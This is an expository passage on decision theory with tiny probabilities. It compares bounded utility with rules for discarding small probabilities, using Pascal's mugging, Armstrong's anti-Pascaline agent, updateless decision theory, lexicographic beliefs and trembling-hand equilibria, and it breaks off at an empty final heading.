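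Many people are confident that they would refuse a bet with a small enough chance of winning, whatever the prize, but fewer think that their utility is bounded. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* (2015), one commenter argued that such refusals conflict with unbounded utility, because someone with unbounded utility must be willing to pay $100 for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of some reward (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Another participant suggested keeping utility unbounded and assuming that probabilities fall faster than utilities rise, so that nobody ever faces such a bet. The first commenter replied that he would refuse the bet even if he knew the odds were exactly one in a googolplex. For anyone who shares his refusal, this seems to be a good reply, because assuming that such bets never arise doesn't explain why someone would refuse one if it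 did.

### Is every bound either too low or too high?

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a post defending bounded utility, objected that a bound low enough to matter in practice makes the agent look indifferent to scale, while an astronomically high bound makes the agent behave in practice as if it had none. The original poster replied that the bound should be somewhat higher than the best future one could hope for, and that the post did not aim to be practical. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, agrees with the commenter's second point, at least to the extent that an agent with a high enough bound would also pay the mugger.

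The charge of indifference to scale is too strong, because a bounded utility function can rank all outcomes in the same order as an unbounded one. In another online discussion, someone imagined two buttons, one that cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer and another that cures 1,000,000 and gives the agent a dollar. Even with so much utility already secured, a bounded agent can prefer curing one more person to getting the dollar. Bounding the utility function changes how much risk the agent will take for a better outcome.

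Some bounds lie between the two extremes. Ten billion people who each live 80 happy years have about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ happy days between them. Suppose an agent's upper bound is 10¹⁵ days away and its utility has the same shape as in the table. It gives those ten billion lives 77% of the utility they would have if every day counted equally, so it is far from indifferent to them. Yet at Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the best possible prize is worth only a tenth of a day to this agent, so it refuses to hand over its wallet.

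An agent who values a prize at X times some sacrifice must still make that sacrifice for any chance of the prize greater than about 1/X. The agent with a bound of 10¹⁵ days would give up a day for a one-in-a-trillion chance of bringing about those ten billion lives, since the expected gain is more than 200 days. Some people will think that reasonable. Those who think it a mugging need a lower bound, and must accept that they care less about scale.

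An agent with a very high utility bound behaves like an unbounded one only down to some probability. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this fraction makes almost no difference to it, so an unbounded agent still pays the mugger, while an agent with a D/c of 10⁵⁰ refuses. But the bounded agent may still spend its life on long shots that are less improbable. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that an agent with a massive finite bound would probably find better ways to pursue enormous utility than giving money to muggers. That would keep it from paying the mugger, but someone who found the mugging absurd may find those other pursuits little better.

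### Rules that discard small probabilities

Another way to refuse the mugger is to treat the probability that he is telling the truth as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this approach for the St Petersburg game in 1714, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen describes how others have developed the idea. More recently, Smith has argued that a rational agent may discard small probabilities, and Monton has argued that it must.

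Views that discard small probabilities need a cut-off. The naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily chances of death for men aged 47 and 37. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), though he allows the figure to vary from person to person within reason.

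Under Monton's cut-off of one in two quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), Pascal can keep his wallet, because he gave a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger keeping his promise, and the rule sets that to zero. But he gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to the mugger having the powers he claimed. If he had been as confident of the promise as of the powers, the probability would have been above the cut-off. With unbounded utility, he would then have had to give up his wallet, or any other sure good, however great, for a large enough promise. Beckstead and Thomas, and later Kosonen, object that a chance of one in two quadrillion is hardly a better reason to do this than a slightly smaller chance. Kosonen adds that a vague cut-off might reduce this problem somewhat.

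For a bounded agent, halving an outcome's probability always halves its contribution to expected utility, however small the probability already is. The threshold c/D is only the point below which even the best conceivable prize isn't worth what the agent would give up for it. Near that threshold, accepting and refusing an offer of the prize have almost the same expected utility, so an agent that slightly misjudges which side it is on loses little expected utility.

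Discarding rules also differ in what they discard. Kosonen distinguishes several versions.

| Rule | What the agent ignores | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Outcomes less probable than the cut-off | A tiny chance of a prize counts as no better than nothing |
| Lexical discounting | The same outcomes, except when breaking ties | The agent can still pick an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse |
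| State discounting | Worlds, or groups of worlds, less probable than the cut-off | The choice depends on how the agent groups the worlds |
| Tail discounting | Each option's best and worst results, up to the cut-off probability at either end | The agent can end up paying for something it could have kept for free |

The last difficulty affects all four rules, because mixing gambles can push a probability below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 10⁻⁶, and an agent prefers a 10⁻⁵ chance of a vast prize to a small sure gain. Now suppose it holds a ticket that gives it a 1% chance of receiving the first option, and it can exchange this for a ticket that gives it a 1% chance of receiving the second. Its overall chance of the vast prize is now 10⁻⁷, which it ignores, so it will pay a little to make the exchange. If the 1% chance comes up, it will pay again to change back. Either way, it loses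 money compared with keeping the original ticket. An agent with bounded utility makes no such trades, because the 1% multiplies the expected utility of both options and so doesn't change their order.

Tail discounting is also sensitive to events the agent can't influence. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, imagines a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and funding research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. With any plausible cut-off, the agent ignores the research's chance of success. But suppose there was already a 1% chance of 10²⁷ happy lives, whatever the agent did. That outcome is then too probable to be in the tail, so the extra 10⁻¹⁸ counts, and the agent funds the research. Barrett prefers a version that discards tiny probabilities of *making* an enormous difference, compared with what would have happened anyway. The 1% chance hardly matters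 under the bounded utility function N/(N + 10¹⁰). With or without it, saving the 1,000 lives adds about 10⁻⁷ to expected utility, and funding the research adds less than 10⁻¹⁸.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discarding small-probability outcomes, even one whose cut-off varies with the context, either brings back the reckless verdicts it was supposed to prevent or gives the agent circular preferences.

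Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* defends a more modest practice. Evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, and in such cases there may be good reason to round the probability down to zero. This is a claim about what to believe, so it avoids the awkward idea that the principles of choice change at some probability. A bounded agent can also round down in this way, but it has less need to, because it only has to know that the probability is below its threshold to refuse the mugger.

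### A million small risks

Another of the proposed cut-offs depends on how long one lives. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests ignoring a chance if one would expect it to come up less than once in a lifetime of such chances. Someone who accepted a deal with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and would almost certainly never win. The post concedes that the rule as it stands would also tell people not to wear seat belts. Commenters found further problems. If a terrible event happens every 80.01 years, a person with 80 years to live should ignore it, but if it happens every 79.99 years, preventing it should take over their life. (A gradual spread of possible lifespans would smooth this out.)

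Grouping is a more serious problem. One commenter imagined that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million different diseases. An agent who ignores one-in-a-million chances and considers the diseases one at a time will ignore them all. But if the risks are independent, the probability of catching at least one disease is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

An agent who asks about "some disease or other" therefore finds a 63% risk and changes its diet, even though only the description of the facts differs.

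Suppose that a healthy diet lowers a bounded agent's utility by 1 unit and that illness lowers it by 100, no matter how many diseases the agent catches. On an unhealthy diet, the worlds in which the agent falls ill have a total probability of 0.63, so its expected loss is 63 units. The sum is the same whether the agent adds up these worlds all together or disease by disease, as long as it counts each world once. If further diseases made things worse, the expected loss would be larger but still wouldn't depend on the grouping.

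Neglecting a set S of improbable worlds is nearly harmless when the *total* probability of everything neglected is small. An agent who neglects a million sets of worlds, each with a probability of one in a million, may have neglected most of what could happen.

The small risks can also fall on different people. In a case that Kosonen calls Celebratory Gunfire, someone shoots into the air in a crowded place. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will very probably hit somebody. If one discards each person's risk, the shooting is better for everyone, and a principle that favours whatever is better for everyone would approve of it. An agent that weighs the risks in proportion finds no such unanimity if a wound is bad enough. (Kosonen also shows that bounded utilities can come into conflict with the same principle by another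 route.)

### Barrington's charges

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises four objections to ignoring improbable possibilities. Most of the examples concern people who regard breaking a moral duty as infinitely bad, though Barrington says the objections apply to every rule for ignoring such possibilities. A bounded agent can't regard anything as infinitely bad, so each harm below is large but finite.

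The first objection to discarding small probabilities is that the verdict can depend on how outcomes are grouped. Boris and Doris are military commanders who each want to test a missile with a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will kill 100 civilians. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, and kill either 99 or 101. If probabilities below 0.003 are ignored, Boris has to take the risk into account and is not permitted to fire. Doris is permitted to, because her two bad outcomes have a probability of only 0.002 each. If a bounded agent assigns a utility of 10 to a successful test and −100 to each death, the expected loss from a malfunction is 40 in both cases, so the agent runs neither test.

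Barrington argues against lowering the cut-off when there are more possibilities. In the example, a third commander, Morris, has a slightly safer missile, so the risk of malfunction is just below 0.003 and he may fire. A lottery is then added that gives him one of many different prizes if the test succeeds. Each prize is so improbable that the cut-off has to fall for the prizes to count. But then the malfunction counts too and Morris may no longer fire, so an added benefit has made a permitted act forbidden. For an agent with bounded utility, the lottery can only add to the expected utility of firing.

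Barrington considers a doctor who ignores risks below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Mixing in a chemical turns the dose pink and makes it a hundred times as likely to kill. Both risks are below the cut-off, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. A bounded agent does, because the pink dose raises the chance of death by 99 in 100 million and brings no benefit.

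One could move the cut-off to a point between the two risks, so that only the pink dose counts as dangerous. But if a blue vaccine with a risk of one in a billion then becomes available, the cut-off has to move again, and the ordinary dose becomes unacceptable. The doctor, who preferred the ordinary dose to no vaccine, now prefers no vaccine to the ordinary dose, merely because a third vaccine is available. A bounded agent's expected utility for the ordinary dose does not depend on which other vaccines are available.

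The third charge is that the agent ignores how bad the improbable outcomes are. Barrington gives the example of a car that would set off all the world's nuclear warheads if it hit a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting someone on the way to work is small enough to ignore, an agent who ignores it will be as willing to drive this car as a normal one. Suppose instead that a bounded agent assigns utility 1 to a day at work, −10⁵ to hitting someone and −10⁹ to the end of all life. With a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident, the expected loss from driving is 0.01 in the normal car and 100 in the other, so this agent drives the normal car to work but would stay at home rather than drive the other.

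The bounded agent doesn't avoid this problem entirely, though. Close to the lower bound, a disaster and a much worse disaster have almost the same utility, so a small chance of one lowers expected utility almost as much as the same chance of the other. The agent still prefers the lesser disaster if its utilities keep falling as things get worse, but it will give up very little to face that one instead of the greater one.

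Finally, ignoring a possibility distorts other choices that depend on it. Suppose you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is at home, and the chance that he is at home tonight is one in 365. You ignore chances below one in 350, so you may play. A billionaire friend then offers a bet: he will pay you $1 billion if your housemate is at home, and you will pay him a cent if not. You have set the probability to zero, so the bet looks like a certain loss of one cent and you decline. Using a different cut-off for each act doesn't help if playing a particular trumpet also counts as accepting the bet, because you would have to both ignore the possibility and consider it when choosing a single act. An agent with bounded utility uses the one-in-365 probability in every choice. If playing is worth 10, it plays as long as breaking the promise would be a loss of less than 3,640, and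 it also takes the bet.

### Armstrong's anti-Pascaline agent

Armstrong proposed his anti-Pascaline agent as an idea for controlling artificial intelligence. The agent chooses once among policies that specify what it will do in every situation. It has a utility function and a small probability q, which Armstrong calls its precision. For each policy, it finds the utility that the policy has only a probability q of reaching or exceeding, and treats any higher utility as equal to that level. It does the same at the bottom of the scale. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility after this clipping.

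Armstrong asked whether this agent would give its own precision to subagents it built to apply the same method to each decision separately. He considered coupons that have a negligible price and yield 1 unit of utility with some probability. A "double" coupon yields 2.

| What the subagent will be offered | What the agent wants it to do | Precision the agent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A coupon with a chance of 0.75q | Not buy | q will do |
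| A coupon with a chance of 1.5q | Buy | q will do |
| A coupon with a chance of 0.75q, twice | Buy both | Below 0.75q |
| A coupon with a chance of 1.5q, but only if a fair coin lands heads | Not buy | Above 1.5q |
| On heads, a coupon with a chance of 1.5q; on tails, a double one with the same chance | Buy either | q will do |
| On heads, a coupon with a chance of 0.75q; on tails, a double one with a chance of 1.5q | Buy either | Below 0.75q |
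| On heads, a coupon with a chance of 0.75q; on tails, a double one with a chance of 1.05q | Buy neither | Above 1.05q |

In the third row, the two coupons together have a nearly 1.5q chance of paying out, so the agent wants both, but a subagent considering them one at a time would refuse each. In the fourth row, the coin halves the overall chance to 0.75q, so the agent no longer wants a coupon that the subagent would buy. The agent may therefore set the subagents' precision lower than, higher than, or equal to its own, depending on the world it expects them to face.

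An agent that simply maximised expected utility would want every coupon in the table, since each is worth more than its negligible price. It would want its subagents to do the same, and would have no precision to adjust. Armstrong assumes that the gains from separate decisions add up. If they did not, for example when total utility is close to a bound, a subagent would also need to know how much the others had already gained.

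Commenters wondered whether the design was really just a bound on utility. One considered an agent that can give up 1 unit of utility for a q/2 chance of a prize worth 4/q. The chance has an expected value of 2, more than the agent would give up, yet it refuses. The commenter concluded that the agent's designers must not really value the prize so highly, and should build an agent with the utility function they do have. Armstrong answered that any fixed bound is arbitrary, and that people are much less sure of their values in extreme cases than in everyday ones. His design also behaves differently from a bounded utility function. The agent won't give up even a billionth of a unit for a prize whose probability is just below q, but it may give up a great deal when the probability is just above q. An expected-utility maximiser would refuse the first trade only if the prize were almost worthless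 to it.

Small risks add up for this agent's short-sighted subagents, as they do for any agent that ignores each one separately. Another commenter imagined a self-driving car that ignored risks below 0.0001 and so overtook despite oncoming traffic. If each manoeuvre carried a crash risk of just under 1 in 10,000, the car would have about a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 10,000 manoeuvres.

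### What discarding preserves

The best defense of discarding small probabilities is that it doesn't limit the value of certain outcomes. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asked why one shouldn't value saving a billion lives for certain a thousand times as much as saving a million for certain, but place almost no value on a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. An agent with bounded utility can't keep valuing certain outcomes in proportion to the number of lives saved when the numbers are large enough.

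Barrett argues in more detail that if happy lives are good, it seems arbitrary to count each additional one for less than the one before, and that it is even harder to believe this about lives of suffering. Barrett accepts that utility could be bounded while value is not, but thinks bounded utility still gives the wrong results at ordinary probabilities. Suppose the research has a 0.9 chance of producing 10²⁷ lives, while the charity still saves 1,000 for certain. The research is intuitively better, but Barrett argues that an agent with bounded utility will choose the charity if the world is already close enough to the bound.

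The agent chooses the charity only if the utility function is shaped so that 1,000 lives close more than about nine tenths of the remaining distance to the bound. With the function N/(N + 10¹⁰), they never close more than a ten-millionth of it, however many lives there are already, so the agent always funds the research. But a larger guaranteed number of lives produces the verdict that Barrett objects to. Starting from zero, 10¹¹ lives have a utility of 0.909, so this agent prefers them to a 0.9 chance of any number of lives. Under every bounded utility function, the agent prefers some guaranteed number of lives to a 0.9 chance of any larger number, which is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

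Barrington reports a case from Monton that is meant to favour discarding. You have 1,000 days to live and can stake 999 of them on a St Petersburg game limited to 999 tosses, with a prize of 2ⁿ days if the first heads comes on toss n. The expected prize is 999 days, but you have a 7/8 chance of being left with fewer than ten. Monton holds that the value of days of life has no bound, so bounded utility can't be the reason to refuse. Yet discarding and bounded utility give similar answers here. With Monton's cut-off, only the first 50 tosses count and the game is worth about 50 days. With the bounded function from the first table, it is worth about 29.

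Bounding utility and discarding small probabilities differ over vast goods at ordinary probabilities, where discarding lets an agent keep counting every life equally. The drawback is that the agent also counts every life equally at every other probability above the cut-off. An agent with unbounded utility and Monton's threshold would give up 10¹¹ lives for a 0.9 chance of enough more lives, as Barrett would wish, but would also give them up for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of enough more.

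## Ties, and when improbable worlds decide the choice

Suppose a passenger is choosing between two aeroplane seats that are identical except that one is nearer to an emergency exit. On an ordinary flight, the passenger would be equally happy in either. An accident in which the distance to the exit matters is extremely improbable, but it is the only reason to prefer one seat over the other, so the passenger should take the one nearer the exit.

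When two options tie outside S, the G₀ of the perturbation argument is zero, and the gap between them is just Gₛ, the part that comes from S. Let gₛ be the average difference between the options' utilities within S, which is what the gap would be if the agent knew that the actual world was in S. Then

G = ε · gₛ

Multiplying the gap by a positive ε makes it smaller but doesn't change its sign, so the agent prefers whichever option does better in S, whether S has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a googolplex.

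The loss from neglecting S is still at most Rε, so a smaller ε makes a mistake less serious. A passenger who sits down without thinking about accidents loses almost no expected utility. S can also decide the choice in a near-tie, where the options differ outside S by no more than Rε. Near-ties can arise when there are very many options or when every option's utility is close to the bound.

### Free precautions and symmetry

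The seat near the exit is better in S and equally good everywhere else, so S decides the choice. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100, S has a probability of one in a million, and the seat near the exit adds 40 to the passenger's utility in S. That seat then adds 0.00004 to expected utility. If the other seat is slightly warmer and the passenger values the warmth at 0.0001, the warmer seat is the better choice. Most precautions take at least a little time or attention, so few of them produce an exact tie outside the improbable world.

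Options can also tie because the ordinary worlds are symmetric. Suppose someone can bet for free on either heads or tails, and a winning bet is worth 1 unit of utility. In every ordinary world one bet wins and the other loses, but for each world in which heads wins there is an equally probable one in which tails wins, so the bets tie. If the bettor also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has two heads, heads is the better bet by one millionth of a unit. If a coin with two tails is just as likely, the bets tie in S too.

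Changes to the probabilities of ordinary worlds can break the tie between the two bets. If an ordinary coin lands tails with probability 0.500001, tails is ahead by 0.000002 outside S, which is twice what the two-headed coin adds to heads. No such change can break the tie between the seats, because they have the same utility in every ordinary world.

### Choosing after improbable evidence

Suppose both engines of an airliner fail on one flight in a million (an invented figure). The pilot must then glide to a distant runway, with an expected utility of 20, or land on a nearby river, with an expected utility of 80. Before take-off, planning to use the river instead of the runway if the engines fail raises a plan's expected utility by only 0.00006, which is the difference of 60 multiplied by one in a million.

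When the engines fail, the pilot learns that the actual world is in S. The worlds outside S drop out, and the probabilities of those in S must now add up to 1, so the pilot divides each of them by ε:

p(w | S) = p(w)/ε

Every world in S becomes a million times as probable, and the difference in expected utility between the two landings rises from 0.00006 to 60. The pilot's utilities and their bound are the same as before take-off, but S now has a probability of 1, so it can shift a comparison by as much as R.

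Weaker evidence has a smaller effect, but the effect can still be large. Suppose a warning light comes on before every double engine failure and also, by mistake, on one in 10,000 of the other flights. When the light comes on, the probability of a double failure rises from 0.000001 to about 0.0099. Suppose also that turning back at once would raise the pilot's utility by 60 if both engines were going to fail and lower it by 0.3 otherwise. Turning back was not worthwhile before the light came on, but now it raises expected utility by about 0.3. Whether an agent can safely neglect S therefore depends on the probability of S at the time of the choice.

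An agent that neglects S for now should keep a record of the probabilities there. If it sets them to zero, dividing by ε when the evidence arrives gives 0/0. Game theorists met a similar difficulty in models where a player who once gives probability zero to a type of opponent must go on doing so, whatever happens later. In *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, van Damme (1991) credits Madrigal, Tan and Werlang with showing that this rule can leave a game without any equilibrium. In his example, a player first makes a move that only the first type would make in equilibrium, then one that only the second type could have a motive to make. The rule forbids the natural reaction, which is to revise the earlier belief.

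### Choosing a policy in advance

The pilot could also choose a *policy* before take-off, which fixes an act for each piece of evidence that might arrive. Two policies that differ only in what the pilot does after a double engine failure have the same outcome on every other flight, so they tie outside S. The river policy has a higher expected utility by 0.00006, and the river landing will be ahead by 60 if the engines fail.

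The two figures have the same sign because one is the other multiplied by ε. If ε is above zero and the outcome in each world depends only on what the agent does there, the best policy always prescribes the act that is best after seeing the evidence, so the agent will do the same thing whether it plans in advance or waits.

This agreement holds only if the agent picks the very best policy. If the pilot accepts any policy within 0.0001 of the best, that policy can prescribe any act after a double failure, including the worst one. An agent that neglects S should therefore leave its choice in S open rather than commit to an arbitrary act. Planning in advance makes sense when there will be no time to think, but for one flight it is worth at most Rε. An airline with ten million flights a year would expect ten double failures a year, so it has much more reason to plan for them.

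### When a predictor responds to the policy

Policies that differ only in S may still have different utilities in the other worlds if something in those worlds depends on what the agent *would* do in S. Suppose a reliable predictor examines the agent beforehand. If it finds that the agent would give up everything on reaching S, it gives the agent an extra 0.01 units of utility in all the other worlds. Without this bonus, the agent's utility outside S is 50. In S, the agent gets 100 if it refuses and 0 if it gives everything up.

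| Policy | Utility outside S (probability 0.999999) | Utility in S (probability 0.000001) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything up in S | 50.01 | 0 | 50.00995 |
| Refuse in S | 50 | 100 | 50.00005 |

The first policy is better by about 0.0099. Losing the whole range in S lowers expected utility by only 0.0001, about a hundredth of the reward's value. Even if the predictor is imperfect, the first policy is better as long as it raises the chance of the reward by more than about one percentage point.

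The perturbation argument still holds here if the options are policies. The first policy leads by almost 0.01 outside S, far more than Rε, so nothing in S can reverse the choice. The probable worlds therefore determine what the agent should plan to do in the improbable ones. In the engine example, by contrast, the policies tied outside S, so the choice between them depended on the improbable worlds.

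An agent that chooses one act at a time will not carry out the plan. Once it learns that it is in S, the worlds with the reward have a probability of zero, and it compares 100 with 0 and refuses. The predictor can foresee this, so such an agent never receives the reward. *Updateless* choice means picking the policy that is best by the original probabilities and then following it whatever the evidence turns out to be. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for it. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

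EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events E, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the weight that E has if the agent follows f. The algorithm finds the best mapping before it looks at any input. When the input arrives, it looks up the corresponding output.

The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's post to August 2009, five months after Vladimir Nesov introduced a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for money if the coin lands tails, and if the coin lands heads it pays a much larger sum, but only to an agent who would have paid on tails. According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential decision theory, the two most common theories, recommend refusing once the coin has landed tails, although they would have recommended agreeing before the toss. An agent that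 foresees this has a reason to commit itself to paying, or to modify itself, in advance.

The conflict is much sharper when the evidence is improbable. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a choice between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, so taking it means burning to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if it predicted that the agent would take the right box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases (10⁻²⁴). Functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory due to Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends taking the left box. Because an agent disposed to do so almost always finds no bomb and saves $100, it counts this policy as better unless burning to death is about 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. The critique objects that the agent can see the bomb, and that when no uncertainty is left,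 one should take the option with the highest utility.

A defender can reply that the agent is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost against enormous odds, but the gambler can no longer take back the bet, whereas the agent facing the bomb still has a choice. The recommendation also depends on what exactly the predictor examined. If it considered only how the agent would behave on seeing an empty left box, the agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right one when it isn't, and policy and act don't conflict.

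*On Functional Decision Theory* traces the disagreement to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent to have it, and rejects that idea because a predictor can reward people for being irrational. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by another critic, at most a handful of academic decision theorists accept the theory. Both sides can agree that the agent would do well to commit itself beforehand if it could. They disagree about what it should do if it reaches S without having committed, and a bound on utility does not settle that.

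### Beliefs in ranked order

In a tie outside S, the sign of the gap is the same for every positive ε, but when ε is exactly zero the gap vanishes and the options tie overall. Ignoring worlds of probability zero is therefore different from taking the limit as their probability shrinks. To see what the limit is, let g₀ be the average difference between the options outside S. The total gap is

G = (1 − ε) · g₀ + ε · gₛ

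If g₀ is not zero, G has the same sign as g₀ once ε is small enough. If g₀ is zero, G has the same sign as gₛ. In the limit, the agent compares the options outside S first and considers S only if they tie. This ordering is *lexicographic*, as in a dictionary, which sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. As with the perturbation argument, no single positive ε is small enough for every pair of options.

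Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, turned this ordering into a general theory for a finite number of worlds. The agent has one utility function and a ranked list of probability distributions, p₁, p₂ and so on. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility under p₁. If options tie for the highest, it compares them under p₂, and it continues down the list until it finds a difference.

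Their example is a die that might land on one of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. The agent's first-ranked belief gives each face a probability of 1/6, and its second-ranked belief gives each edge a probability of 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. The other pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. With utility equal to money, the agent prefers the first bet whenever v is above 1, even by a fraction of a cent. When v is exactly 1, the bets tie at an expected utility of 1/6 under the first-ranked belief, and the agent prefers the second bet because it also pays on the edges, so no value of v makes the agent indifferent.

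If an edge paid a billion dollars instead of one, the agent would still prefer the first bet at v = 1.01. Ranked beliefs therefore keep the edges from outweighing the faces even if utility is unbounded, but only because the agent treats an edge as infinitely less likely than a face. The probability that a real die lands on an edge is presumably tiny but not infinitesimal, and neither is the 10⁻¹⁶ that Pascal gave the mugger's promise. Moving such possibilities to a lower rank would need a separate justification.

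In the example so far, a corner has probability zero at both ranks, so the agent doesn't care what would happen there. Adding a third-ranked belief that gives each corner a probability of 1/8 changes this. Blume and colleagues prove that when every world has a positive probability at some rank, the agent's choices are *admissible*, meaning that it never picks an option that is no better than another in any world and worse in at least one. The better option's expected utility is at least as high at every rank, and strictly higher at the first rank that gives a positive probability to a world where that option is strictly better, so the agent prefers it.

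An agent with ranked beliefs can also update on evidence that had a probability of zero. Suppose the agent learns that the die has landed on an edge. This had zero probability under its first-ranked belief, so the agent drops that belief and uses the second-ranked one instead. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the option that is better in S will therefore also choose that option if it learns that it is in S, as the pilot did.

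The same outcome can appear at more than one rank. Suppose an agent's first-ranked belief is that a coin is fair, and its second-ranked belief gives probability one half each to heads and to the coin landing on its edge. Heads appears at both ranks because the toss might be rigged to produce it. Bet A pays 2 on heads, and bet B pays 1 on heads and 1 on tails. Both have an expected payoff of 1 under the first-ranked belief, so the second-ranked belief breaks the tie, and A wins by 1 to 0.5. If B also paid 2 on the edge, B would win by 1.5 to 1.

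The same preferences can come from a single probability distribution that includes *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every positive ordinary number. The agent can then add, multiply and divide as usual. After learning S, it can divide by ε even if ε is infinitesimal, which it could not do if ε were zero.

### Trembling hands

Ranked beliefs are especially useful in game theory, where a player may be sure what an opponent will do but still need to consider the alternatives. In the game below, each player picks an option without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

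| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Top and Left form one, and so do Bottom and Right. If the column player is certain to choose Right, the row player gets 0 either way, and the same is true for the column player if the row player is certain to choose Bottom. Yet Top is never worse than Bottom and is sometimes better.

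*Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) removed such equilibria by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose each player who intends one option takes the other with probability ε. If the column player intends Right, Left still happens with probability ε, so the row player's expected payoff is (1 − ε)ε from intending Top and ε² from intending Bottom. With ε equal to 0.001, these are 0.000999 and 0.000001. Top is better for every positive ε below one half, and by the same reasoning Left is better for the column player, so Bottom and Right are no longer an equilibrium once mistakes are possible.

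The improbable set here contains the worlds in which the opponent chooses an option by mistake. Top and Bottom tie in all other worlds, so the improbable ones decide the choice. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if equilibria of the game with mistakes approach it as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero, with every option always having some chance of being chosen by mistake. In the game above, only the combination of Top and Left qualifies. Selten, quoted by van Damme, describes the idea as treating "complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality".

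Ranked beliefs give the same result without any mistakes. The row player's first-ranked belief is that the opponent will choose Right, and the second is that the opponent will choose Left. The sequel by Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), characterises perfect equilibria in this way.

Selten developed the idea for games played in stages. Suppose player 1 can end the game at once or pass the move to player 2, who can then either cooperate or harm both players. If player 1 expects harm, ending the game is best, and player 2 loses nothing by planning harm because player 2 never gets to move. This is a Nash equilibrium, although player 2 would not carry out the plan if given the move. It is the policy problem with ε equal to zero, where a policy can be best in advance without prescribing the best act after the evidence. If player 1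 sometimes passes the move by mistake, the harmful plan slightly lowers player 2's expected utility, so player 2 drops it.

The mistakes can also lead to a worse result for everyone. *Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) uses a larger game whose top left corner is the first game with its labels rearranged.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
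| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

B and R form a Nash equilibrium that gives both players 2. But M is as good as B for the row player if the column player chooses R, and better if the column player slips and chooses C, so the row player switches to M. The column player switches to C for the same reason, and they end up with 1 each in the game's only perfect equilibrium. If the chance of a slip is one in a thousand, switching to M gains the row player only a thousandth of a unit while the opponent still intends R, but each player loses a whole unit once both have switched. As in the predictor example, an agent's response to improbable worlds affects what happens in probable ones, because the other player anticipates it. The limit of Rε on the loss from neglecting S applies only when the opponent's behaviour stays fixed.

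The choice also depends on which mistakes the players think are likely. Roger Myerson argued that people try harder to avoid more harmful mistakes, so these should be much less probable than minor ones. Under his stricter standard, *proper* equilibrium, if one option is worse for a player than another, its probability must be at most a tiny fraction of the other's. Van Damme shows that a player who fears their own later mistakes more than the opponent's may hand over a decision, even though keeping it would never be worse and might be better. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, propose a standard that excludes such choices.

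The improbable set S could contain worlds with different payoffs instead of mistakes. In the game played in stages, suppose there is a tiny chance that the act that normally harms both players would benefit both, and that only player 1 would know this. If player 1 unexpectedly passes the move, player 2 may take this as a sign that the act is beneficial and carry it out. Player 1 therefore has a good reason to end the game in the ordinary case, where the act is harmful. A tiny uncertainty about payoffs thus supports the equilibrium that a tiny chance of mistakes rules out. Since both uncertainties can be arbitrarily small, the choice in a tie can depend on which worlds S contains, however improbable S is.

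### Worlds of probability zero

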